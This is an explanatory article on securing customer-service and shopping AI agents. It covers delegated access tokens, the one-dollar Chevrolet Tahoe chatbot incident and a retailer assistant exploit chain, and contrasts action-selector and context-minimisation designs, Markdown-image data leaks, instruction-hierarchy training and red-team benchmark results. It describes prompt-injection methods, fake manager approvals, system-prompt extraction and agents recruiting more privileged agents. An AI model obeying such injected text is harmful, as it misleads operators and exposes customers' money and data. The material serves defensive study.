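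In an internal test in 2025, ServiceNow's own security team talked an agent for routine human resources requests into changing employees' salaries. ServiceNow's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, disclosed the test, which Cross (2026) describes in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*. Cross attributes the result to the agent's permissions, and this seems right, because an agent that answers routine questions doesn't need to write to salary records. A better-trained model might have refused that request but accepted a differently worded one.

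Unused agents are an easy place to start. Costello told TechInformed that after a flaw like this one, every agent "becomes a potential weapon", including those nobody uses. ServiceNow's administration tools flag agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. A newly installed example agent would still be available for its first three months, so it would be safer for vendors to ship example agents switched off.

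An agent that can create any record is useful for many jobs. Replacing it with narrow agents takes more work, because a company with twenty of them has to review and maintain them all. That work is worthwhile for agents that outsiders can reach. The retailer could keep a broader agent for a few employees, behind a separate login and on a part of the network that the public can't reach.

### Delegated access tokens

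The systems behind an agent can enforce these limits only if they can identify the user the agent is working for. Many agents log in to a database with one powerful account of their own, so the database has to rely on the runtime to request the right orders.

A delegated access token is a credential that lets one program act for a particular user, within stated limits and for a short time. For the retailer, it could work as follows:

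1. Dana logs in, and the agent's server receives Dana's login token.
2. The server presents this token to the retailer's login service and asks for one that the returns agent can use with the order system.
3. The login service issues a new signed token.
4. The runtime attaches it to each call to the order system, without showing it to the model.
5. The order system verifies the signature and applies the limits itself.

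The contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "user":      "C-2087",
  "agent":     "returns-agent",
  "may":       ["read orders", "file returns"],
  "valid_for": "order-system",
  "expires":   "10:45"
}
```

Forwarding Dana's original login token would be simpler, but that token may also allow changes to Dana's address and payment cards. Any system that received it could use it elsewhere in Dana's name. The delegated token works with only one system and soon expires. It also includes both Dana's identity and the agent's, so the order system's log can show whether Dana filed a return through the website or the agent filed it.

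The token is only as reliable as the login behind it. If the retailer's login service issued a token to anyone who supplied Dana's email address, its signature would be valid and the order system would accept it. The retailer would be repeating ServiceNow's mistake, but it would be harder to see because every later check would succeed.

### When the client is another organisation's agent

Suppose Dana uses a shopping assistant from another company, and the assistant contacts the retailer's returns agent about the desk. The assistant has its own credential, which lets the retailer verify which company is calling but not whether Dana asked for anything. The assistant is in the same position as ServiceNow's providers, and an "on behalf of Dana" field in its request is no better evidence that she did than the email address was.

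The retailer can ask Dana directly for approval once, when Dana connects the assistant. The assistant sends Dana to the retailer's own login page, where Dana logs in and approves a short list of actions. The retailer then gives the assistant a delegated token for Dana's account only. If attackers later break into the assistant's company, they can act for the customers who connected it, within the limits those customers approved. With a shared secret and linking by email address, they could have acted for all the retailer's customers.

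This adds a step that auto-linking was meant to avoid, and some customers will give up at the login page. A retailer might reasonably require the connection only for orders and refunds, and let unconnected assistants search the catalogue or ask about the returns policy, since anyone may do that.

Everything the assistant writes is client input, even when its token is valid. If it reports that Dana agreed to a refund, she may have agreed, the assistant may have misunderstood, or a web page it read may have contained a prompt injection. The retailer can ask Dana to confirm in her own app, where the assistant can't answer for her.

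Agents inside one organisation can cause similar trouble when they pass work to each other. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* describes earlier research by AppOmni in which a user with few permissions hid instructions in a data field, and an agent working for a more privileged user later read them. That agent then recruited a more powerful agent, which changed records the first user could not have changed. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. By default, ServiceNow put agents into teams and let them discover one another. It told the researchers that this was intentional and clarified its documentation.

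Delegated tokens would help here if each handover could only narrow their permissions. When agent a passes a task to agent b, b should be able to do no more than P(u) ∩ G(a) ∩ G(b). An agent that can only read records then can't get them changed by passing the task to an agent with write access. However, a simple agent can no longer hand a customer on to a specialist with wider permissions, which is often the reason for having several agents. When such a specialist is needed, the user can start it directly. The server then checks the user's right to run it, and the specialist receives the first agent's text only as untrusted input.

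## Customer-service chatbots: when the client can send only words

Even when the server controls identity, history, settings and the choice of agent, a client can still write anything in the message. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, tried this on its sales chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, a programmer asked it for a Python script to see how general it was, and it wrote one. Others joined in after screenshots spread. The Decoder describes how Colin Fraser posed as a manager, told the chatbot what to offer, and got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax lowered from $18,633 to $17,300. Chris Bakke got it to agree to sell a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* quotes the chatbot calling this "a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies".

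The dealership rescinded the offer, according to Futurism. The chatbot apparently had no tool for selling cars, so its promise changed nothing in the dealer's systems. About a day after the first posts, The Autopian tested chatbots from the same supplier, Fullpath, and found that they refused questions unrelated to cars. That restriction blocks requests like the one for a Python script, but it wouldn't have stopped the one-dollar Tahoe offer, which was about buying a car.

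### A shopping assistant with two text boxes

In July 2026, the security company Rein Security published findings about an assistant that could do more than talk. It belongs to a large retailer, which Rein does not name for legal reasons, and it helps shoppers find and compare products. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* lists these stages, all through the public mobile app and without special access:

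1. The product comparison feature fetched pages from outside websites, so the researchers could put their own text in front of the model.
2. The app's ordinary search box had weaker screening than its chat box, which seemed to reject messages that were not about shopping.
3. The assistant disclosed parts of its internal prompt and information about its tools.
4. The researchers built an input that, they say, ran code in the agent's environment on the server.
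5. They found keys for Google Maps in the app's traffic.

Rein's researchers observed some of this directly. They ran the app in an Android emulator and decrypted its traffic, so they could see each request, each answer and the Google Maps keys. Anyone who decrypted the traffic could have found the keys without attacking the agent, so the fifth stage doesn't depend on the other four. The screening is a fairly safe inference from how the two boxes responded.

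The code execution is the most serious claim, and SecurityInfoWatch describes no evidence for it. A model can invent the output of a command that never ran, just as it can invent a system prompt. An effect outside the chat, such as a connection from the retailer's server to a computer that Rein controlled, would be much stronger evidence. Since the retailer is anonymous, outsiders can't check the claim. It is plausible, though, because some assistants do turn customers' words into code and run it. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes a security review that found a component that did this in one of the organisation's own applications.

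Rein told the retailer about the flaws on 13 March, a day after finding them, and reported that they were still open on 16 July. It draws the broad conclusion that companies can't protect agents with gateways that inspect only the text entering and leaving a model, because such gateways don't inspect the tool calls in between. Rein sells a product that monitors what agents do in between, and it makes the same argument in its sales pitch in TFiR. *Rein Security raises $25 million Series A as companies struggle to control* (Orbach, 2026) reports that the company raised $25 million in October. Rein began the project to demonstrate its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right.

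We can draw a narrower lesson with less trust in Rein. Two text boxes led to the same assistant, but the retailer had put its better filter on only one of them. Langflow had similarly checked public workflows on one endpoint but not on another.

### The guiding principle

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed six design patterns that limit what an agent can do instead of relying on filtering out hostile text. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's replies must not do harm later either, for example by leaking private data through a link.

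Two of the patterns, the action selector and context minimisation, can limit what a hostile user can make the agent do. The other four mainly keep third-party text from influencing the agent's decisions.

On a public chatbot, the untrusted input is the customer's own message, which must be able to trigger actions such as a desk return. Applying the principle therefore requires a definition of harm for each user. P(u), the set of actions the operator permits for a verified user, provides most of that definition. The paper's addition concerns the chatbot's replies, which P(u) doesn't cover.

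One of the paper's ten case studies is a furniture retailer whose chatbot answers questions, files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that it reads only the company's own documents and no product reviews, so hidden instructions in its data are unlikely, and the company could probably trace any to an employee. (The assistant that Rein tested would fall outside this case, because it read other people's websites.) They leave other customers' orders to authentication. Two dangers remain, and both arrive in the customer's message:

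- A customer may get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot. The paper cites the one-dollar Tahoe as an example.
- An attacker may trick a customer into pasting a hostile prompt, which makes the chatbot look up that customer's data and send it to the attacker.

In the second case, the server knows for certain that the text came from Dana's account, but Dana didn't write it.

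### Topic classifiers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the retailer's largest problem is keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture. The simplest remedy is a topic classifier, a separate model that labels each message as relevant or irrelevant before the agent reads it. This blocks requests for Python scripts and political essays, but it will also block some real customers' questions, such as whether a desk counts as a business expense.

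The classifier gives one answer for the whole message, so a client can get an irrelevant question through by combining it with a relevant one. If the classifier is a language model, the message can also contain instructions aimed at it. A hostile message may also be entirely on topic. For example, the security company Tenable got Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to suggest Pepsi as a healthier alternative to Coca-Cola.

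The rest of this section shows how several designs handle one hostile message. In it, the client asks how tall a certain bookcase is. In the middle of the question, the client writes that a manager has approved a price of 30 euros and that the agent's reply must confirm it. The catalogue price is 300 euros.

Suppose first that the retailer runs an unrestricted agent, which has `search_products`, a tool called `apply_discount` that accepts any percentage, and freedom to write its own replies:

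1. The topic classifier approves the message, which is about a bookcase.
2. The model calls `search_products` and receives the height and the price.
3. The model reads the result together with the whole message, including the demand.
4. It may answer the question and ignore the demand. It may also confirm the false price in writing, call `apply_discount` for 90%, or do both.

A well-trained model will usually choose the first course, but the client can keep trying. A check on tool calls could stop the 90% discount but not the written confirmation.

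### The action selector

In an action selector, the model only translates a request into one of several prepared actions, and it never sees the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this to a "switch" statement, with which a program chooses among fixed branches. The retailer's list might be:

```
show_product(product)    the catalogue page for one product
show_promotions()        current offers, open to everyone
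show_my_orders()         orders of the logged-in customer
start_return(order)      opens the returns form for one order
ask_employee()           passes the chat to a person
```

The runtime accepts only the name of a listed action from the model, plus a product or order number if the action needs one. It can enforce this format as the model writes by blocking, at each step, any token that would break it.

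The model should respond to the hostile message by choosing `show_product` with the bookcase's number. The customer then sees the catalogue page, which gives a height of 202 cm and a price of 300 euros. The demand may cause the model to choose wrongly and show a lamp, the current offers or an employee's greeting. The demand can't produce a price of 30 euros, because no action sets a price and the model writes no part of the reply.

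For the furniture retailer, the paper describes a variant that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text. The developer writes down the requests that an honest customer might make, and the software measures how close each new message is to them. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

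A value near 1 means the texts have similar meanings. The runtime finds the closest listed request and refuses the message if the similarity is below a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents more wrong actions but also turns away more honest customers who phrase their requests unusually.

The protection depends on what the system does after a match, but the paper says only that it executes "the request". If that means the action stored with the listed request, the runtime discards the customer's text, including the demand for 30 euros. If a developer instead passed the customer's original message to an ordinary agent, the agent would receive the demand too, and the design would be just another topic classifier. The paper's comment that the listed requests are presumably safe to execute suggests the first reading.

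Neither variant can handle a request that the developer didn't foresee. Dana couldn't ask which of two desks would fit better under a sloping ceiling, because a model would have to read both product pages and compare the desks. She also couldn't have the agent look up an order and then decide what to do about it, since the model never sees the order. In another case study, on a file-management assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that this pattern loses most of the benefit of a language model. Since there are only five actions, the retailer might reasonably show a button for each as well, so that a customer whose message doesn't match any action can still get help.

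### Testing the claim of immunity

According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the action selector makes agents "immune to prompt injections". This is right for text from third parties. A malicious product review would appear on Dana's screen with the rest of the catalogue page, but the model would never read it.

For the client's own message, the claim is too strong, and the furniture case study itself acknowledges that a malicious prompt can manipulate the embeddings. The message still decides which action runs. Write L for the list of actions and D(a) for the argument values that the runtime accepts for action a. A client who can steer the selection completely can cause any a(d) with a in L and d in D(a). The security goal therefore requires

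a(d) ∈ P(u), for every a in L and every d in D(a).

The pattern makes this condition practical to check, because the list is short enough for a developer to go through line by line, but it doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. If the retailer added `apply_discount(percent)` to the list and accepted any number from 0 to 100, the hostile message could get its 90% discount even with the action selector working correctly.

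Tenable (2026) reports a real case in which an ordinary action had an unsafe argument. Several online shops use Yuma's chatbot, Chat AI. Without logging in, anyone could give it a customer's email address or an order number and receive the items in the order and the shipping address. Looking up orders is a normal task for a shop's chatbot, so a developer might well have put this lookup on an action selector's list. The selector would then have given out the same addresses, even without prompt injection. The lookup has to take the customer's identity from the verified session, as `show_my_orders` does.

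An action that is safe once may be unsafe when repeated. If the retailer let customers reserve a product for a day without paying, one client could reserve the entire stock. P(u) can rule out a third reservation, but the code that makes reservations has to enforce the limit, because a selector that receives no results can't count reservations.

P(u) also doesn't protect Dana from a hostile prompt she pastes herself, so the list above has `start_return`, which only opens a form. The form shows Dana which desk the return concerns, and she has to press a button herself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people who confirm too many actions stop reading, so the retailer should ask for confirmation only when an action would be hard for Dana to undo.

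### Context minimisation

The retailer may want replies that read like answers instead of catalogue pages. Context minimisation allows a model to write them, but deletes the customer's message first. The paper's own example is a customer who asks for a quote on a new car and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. Applied to the bookcase, the design works like this:

1. The model reads the message and turns it into a query, `{ "product": 4471, "attribute": "height" }`.
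2. The runtime discards the message, along with everything else the model wrote while reading it.
3. The runtime runs the query and gets 202 cm.
4. A fresh model pass, which sees only the query and the result, writes that the bookcase is 202 cm tall.

The model that writes the reply never receives the client's message, which contained the demand for 30 euros. As with the action selector, the client can still influence the query, so the reply may describe the wrong product.

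The protection depends on what the query can hold. If the developer had used a free-text field called `question` instead of `attribute`, the first pass might fill it with "height, at the agreed price of 30 euros", and the demand would survive the deletion. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recognise this problem in a case study of a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms and later writes a reply based on a doctor's answer. Deleting the patient's message isn't enough, because the summary can carry instructions too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest either deleting the summary as well or restricting it to fixed fields with no open-ended text.

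The deleted demand can also return later in the conversation. If Dana next asks whether "it" comes in white, the first pass needs to know what "it" is. Giving both passes all her earlier messages would bring the demand back. The runtime can keep her earlier queries instead, since `product: 4471` is enough to work out what she means.

The drawback is that anything that doesn't fit into the query has no effect on the reply. A customer who uses a wheelchair might ask whether a desk is high enough to sit at. With the query above, the answer would be 74 cm, which is accurate but not very helpful, unless the developer had added a field for the space under the desk.

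The results for the hostile message are as follows. The last column assumes that the query has only fixed fields.

| Possible result | Unrestricted agent | Action selector | Context minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct height | Yes | Yes, on the catalogue page | Yes |
| Wrong product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written promise of 30 euros | Yes | No | Only through the model's own error |
| Off-topic or insulting reply | Yes | No | Only through the model's own error |
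| Actual price of 30 euros | If a tool allows it | If a listed action allows it | If the query step can call a tool that allows it |

The last row shows the same problem in every column, and only the permission check on the tool solves it. The two patterns are worth using for the problems in the two rows above it.

Some businesses will not accept that tradeoff. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes agents that retailers, travel companies and others have built with Anthropic's Claude and put into production. These agents share a simple design, a model in an agent loop, and the guide reports that customers' shopping carts have grown. The guide comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, but shoppers plausibly do prefer an assistant that can compare desks. Such an agent can still satisfy A(u, x) ⊆ P(u) if the runtime checks every call, though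 its operator has to control the replies by other means.

The paper recommends combining patterns. A retailer could, for example, use an agent loop that can access only the public catalogue to give advice, and an action selector to handle orders and refunds. The advice agent might still say something silly, but it couldn't reveal customer data or pay out money.

### Prices and promises

The simplest protection against a one-dollar sale is to keep models from setting prices. The retailer's checkout should calculate the total from the catalogue and from promotions that ordinary code has verified, regardless of the chatbot's output. Akamai, another company that sells security products, advises never giving the model final authority over an important business decision.

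If the agent is to handle discounts at all, the model should be able to request one but not choose its size:

```
request_discount(session, product):
    if product is a display item with recorded damage:
        offer 10 percent
    otherwise:
        offer nothing
```

The client can have the model call this function repeatedly, but the answer will be the same each time. A message about a manager's approval has no effect, because the function doesn't take messages as input. A real manager can record the approval in the staff system, where the function could check for it.

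This protects the retailer's money, but the chatbot may still quote a false price. The software can reduce that risk by supplying the figures itself. The model writes a sentence with placeholders, and the runtime fills them in:

```
Model writes:   The bookcase costs {price} and is {height} tall.
Customer sees:  The bookcase costs 300 euros and is 202 cm tall.
```

The runtime can then reject any reply in which the model itself has written a digit. However, the model could still write "half price" or "free of charge", and no list of forbidden phrases would be complete. Placeholders prevent most accidental errors, but a determined client may get around them unless the retailer also keeps the client's words away from the model that writes the reply.

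The chatbot's promises need similar treatment. When Dana files a return, the code that files it should issue the confirmation, with a reference number and the amount, and the confirmation should look different from the chatbot's own text. A customer who has only a screenshot of the chatbot's promise then has no receipt. The retailer can check the reference number on a confirmation against its records.

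For policy questions, the retailer can use the design of the paper's chatbot for medication leaflets, in which the model finds the relevant passages and the software displays them word for word. A model limited to this role couldn't tell Dana that the retailer accepts returns for ten years, because no passage contains that claim. It could still leave something out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hostile user could persuade the model not to highlight a warning, and a customer could likewise get a returns policy without its exceptions. Displaying the whole section instead of selected sentences would make this harder, but the answer would be longer.

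### Links and images that carry data out

A reply can do harm even if nobody believes it. Many chat windows render Markdown, a simple way of formatting text that can include images. When a reply includes an image, the browser requests it from the image's URL without waiting for a click. If that URL points to an attacker's server and contains Dana's home address, the attacker receives the home address with the request. An ordinary link can carry the same data but works only if Dana clicks it.

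A dishonest customer gains nothing from this, because the chatbot would only be sending that customer's own data. The danger comes from the pasted prompt, or from text on an outside page like those the assistant in Rein's report fetched. A permission check at the tools doesn't help, because no tool call takes place when the data leaves. The runtime permitted the agent to read Dana's address, and the browser then sent it out.

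In March, Drupal (2026) fixed a flaw of this type in the AI module for its website software. The module could preview HTML or Markdown that a model had written, and displaying it could expose secret text from the model's context. Versions 1.1.11 and 1.2.12 contain the fix.

The severity of such a flaw depends on who sees the reply. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* covers a 2025 report by the security firm Pen Test Partners, whose researchers got the rail company's chatbot to display their own HTML and false links. mldangelo objects that they demonstrated no access to anyone else's data and no concrete harm, and counts only one low-severity web bug among the findings. That assessment is fair when customers alter only their own chat window. The flaw would be more serious for the furniture retailer if its employees read the same chats when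 they review refunds, because a customer's HTML could then run in an employee's browser, which is logged in to the staff system.

The safest repair is to accept no web addresses from the model. The chat window displays the model's words as plain text, and the model refers to pages and pictures by name:

```
Model writes:     { "text": "You can start the return here.",
                    "link": "returns_page" }
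Software inserts: the retailer's own address for that page
```

The runtime looks up `returns_page` in a fixed table and rejects any name that isn't there. It looks up product pictures the same way, by product number. Allowing any address on an approved website is more convenient but less secure, because the site may redirect visitors elsewhere or log the requested addresses where an outsider can read them.

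The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a similar distinction by Zenity, also a security vendor. Zenity calls training, filters and written instructions soft boundaries, and technical limits such as blocking image addresses hard ones. Hard boundaries reliably stop some attacks but also remove some features, and Zenity notes that vendors often relax them under competitive pressure. A general assistant is much less useful if it can't link to the web, but a furniture shop's chatbot loses less because the shop already has all the pictures it needs to show.

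## The instruction hierarchy: training models to rank operators above users

Many operators want an agent that can hold an open conversation and write its own replies. Such an agent reads the operator's instructions together with the client's input, and its behaviour depends on which it follows when the two conflict. Since 2024, developers have trained models to follow the operator's instructions over the client's, a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. This has made models much harder to manipulate, but manipulation is still possible, and a public API gives attackers as many attempts as the operator permits.

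### The 2024 paper

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced this approach, argues that prompt injection worked largely because models gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers. It compares this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The paper ranks system messages first, user messages second and tool outputs last.

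A model that ignored all user instructions would be useless, so it has to distinguish requests that fit the operator's instructions from those that conflict with them. In one of the paper's examples, a car sales chatbot should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for one dollar.

Wallace and colleagues built different training examples for the two cases:

- **Requests that fit.** A language model splits a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions. The researchers spread these over the system and user messages and train the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
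- **Requests that conflict.** A language model writes a system prompt with a rule, such as never giving legal advice, and then a user message that tries to get round it. The researchers train the model to answer as if it had never seen the user's instruction, or to refuse if no sensible answer is left.

For narrow tasks such as translation, the researchers treated every instruction inside the text as conflicting with the task. They first ran a model with an added warning to treat such instructions as data, and discarded the cases where the model followed them anyway. They then trained on the remaining answers without the warning, so that the model would behave as if the warning were always there.

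The experiment compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one trained on these examples and one trained without them. The version trained on them did better on all the main security tests. The largest gain, 63%, was in resisting attempts to extract the system prompt. Robustness also rose by up to 34% against kinds of attack absent from the training data. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without the training, helped much less.

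The trained model also refused harmless messages more often in two tests, one with innocent questions about the system prompt and one with requests that only looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working, and they were soon proved right. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison quotes security researcher Johann Rehberger's conclusion that system instructions are "still not a security boundary".

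### Whose instructions prevail now

OpenAI has since added a level to separate its own rules from the operator's. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the current order as system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI controls the system level, and operators put their standing instructions in a developer message.

They also define the rule mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest. Then

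Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the furniture retailer tells its agent to quote only catalogue prices. If Dana asks for an answer in Spanish, some responses satisfy both instructions, and the model should give one of them. If a client demands a price of 30 euros for the 300-euro bookcase, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the demand. A model that took the formula literally would also ignore a harmless question in the same message, such as how tall the bookcase is, so models have to apply the formula to each instruction separately.

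The formula resembles the permission check A(u, x) ⊆ P(u), but no software computes these sets. The model has to infer from ordinary language what each party wants and whether those wishes conflict, and a client can write text designed to mislead it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, combines a few fixed rules with many defaults that operators or users can change. In OpenAI's examples, a fixed rule forbids the model from helping a user make a bomb, even if the operator allows it, but a user can usually override the default against abusive language by asking the model to make fun of them.

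Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators get more trust than users by default, but they may not turn Claude against the users it is serving. Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information about those documents. It should also examine a request to lift a restriction more carefully than a request to be more cautious. Most of the constitution relies on Claude's judgement instead of fixed rules. That may help with cases nobody foresaw, but it makes the model's behaviour harder for an operator to predict.

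### How the labels reach the model

A model can rank messages by role only if its input marks the roles, so the software that converts a conversation into tokens puts special tokens around each message. These tokens are reserved numbers that ordinary text should never produce, so if a client types the characters of a marker, the software should encode them as plain text.

A client therefore shouldn't be able to get a genuine system label just by what it writes, but a runtime that accepts system messages from clients, as some AG-UI servers do, gives the client's text that label. Training makes a model give more influence to any text with a privileged label, including text labelled that way by mistake. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement for this reason.

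Correct labels are still not enough, because models also respond to how a text sounds, as Ye and colleagues found in their role-confusion experiments. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the model internally gives the user's request so much weight that the request overrides the system prompt.

According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models also learn fewer than five labels for levels of privilege, because developers fix the set of roles during training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, adding a level for each user's own configuration, so the model has to learn the right order for ten pairs. Even with five, the retailer could not use the labels to tell the model that one user is a customer and another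 is an employee who may approve refunds, so the runtime has to enforce that difference.

### How well models follow the ranking

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each good answer. Each task had a simple rule, such as never writing a certain word, and a short program that checked whether the answer obeyed it. A second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, then tested and revised them. Some tasks also penalised needless refusals.

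Across 16 tests, average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conflicts between developer and user, which matter most to an operator, it rose from 83% to 95%. The trained model did slightly worse as a chat assistant, with its answers beating those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models as users, with a bonus for success. Each person could revise an attack after seeing the model's replies:

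| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After the new training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After the new training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each answer against the hierarchy. Together, the training and the monitor cut successes by about four-fifths. But a 7.1% success rate is high for people who were mostly not security specialists and made a few dozen attempts each.

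McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, compared 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, running each five times. On average, models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of cases. They upheld the user's task against instructions in tool results in only 69.6%. The averages hide a wide range:

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
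| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security. They used fixed attack templates and did not adapt them to each model, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often against every model.

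Models were worst at obeying limits on which tools they could use. When the system prompt forbade every tool and the user asked for one, the models obeyed the ban only 53.2% of the time. An operator who doesn't want a tool used should therefore remove it from the agent instead of forbidding it in the prompt.

Wording also affected compliance, which rose on average from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule. A stricter version that prescribed an exact refusal scored 85.0%, partly because the test counted any other refusal as a failure. Operators should include such warnings, since they take almost no effort to write, and test them with the model they use.

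*HIPO* (2026) describes a training method that maximises usefulness to the user under the constraint that the model complies with the system prompt. Training can enforce this constraint only on average over the examples, but security requires the model to comply whatever message a client writes.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops every attack in a fixed collection may fail as soon as somebody designs an attack against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested this on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported almost no successful attacks. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence in a loop:

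1. Propose several attack texts.
2. Score how close each came to succeeding.
3. Keep the most promising ones.
4. Use them to produce the next set, and repeat.

They ran the loop with several automated methods and also held a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. Two defences changed only the prompt: one marked which text to trust, and the other repeated the user's task after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive one.

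On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Testing only with automated attacks can therefore make a defence look better than it is.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large computing resources because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. Some of their attacks also used information that a public client would not normally get, such as a detector's confidence score. The study is strong evidence against claims of near-perfect protection, but weaker evidence of how often a shop's chatbot will fail in practice.

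### A public contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping assistant or medical records clerk. They shared $171,800 in prizes for making agents break their stated policies. They succeeded more than 62,000 times in about 1.8 million attempts, and every model failed repeatedly.

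The contest measured attacks by users separately from attacks through third-party content. The percentages give the share of sessions in which an attack succeeded:

| Type of violation | Attack by the user | Attack through third-party content |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
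| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Models resisted users better than they resisted third-party text, as in the later benchmark by McCauley and colleagues. This is somewhat reassuring for the operator of a public API, but a client can retry immediately, whereas someone who plants text on a web page has to wait for an agent to read it.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single query broke the policy in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model, and most models failed in nearly all the jobs within 10 to 100 queries. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer. Many attacks also worked on models they weren't written for, especially if the original target was hard to break.

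### What later models changed

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and most of these results concern third-party content. TechFeed reports that Claude models came close to a perfect score on the benchmark from the 2025 contest, so Anthropic, Gray Swan and two government institutes built a harder one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. On it, Claude Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

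The change is even larger for web browsing. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

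This is real progress, and the 2025 contest is no longer a good guide to how easily the best models fail. However, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample. The attacks in a benchmark also can't adapt to a model released after them. Operators can't easily compare developers either, because, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services.

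Published results for attacks by users are harder to find. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, finds that Mythos 5.1 has better resistance to third-party injection but is relatively weak against claims of authorisation it can't verify. A customer who says that a manager approved a request is making this kind of claim.

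### Small failure rates and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 690 attempts.

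A public service receives that many attempts even without a determined attacker. Suppose the retailer's agent gets 20,000 messages a day and 1% of them are hostile. At p = 0.1%, those 200 hostile messages produce about one success every five days. A model with a tenth of that failure rate would still fail about seven times a year.

Real attempts are not independent, as published results for several Claude models show. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt:

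| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
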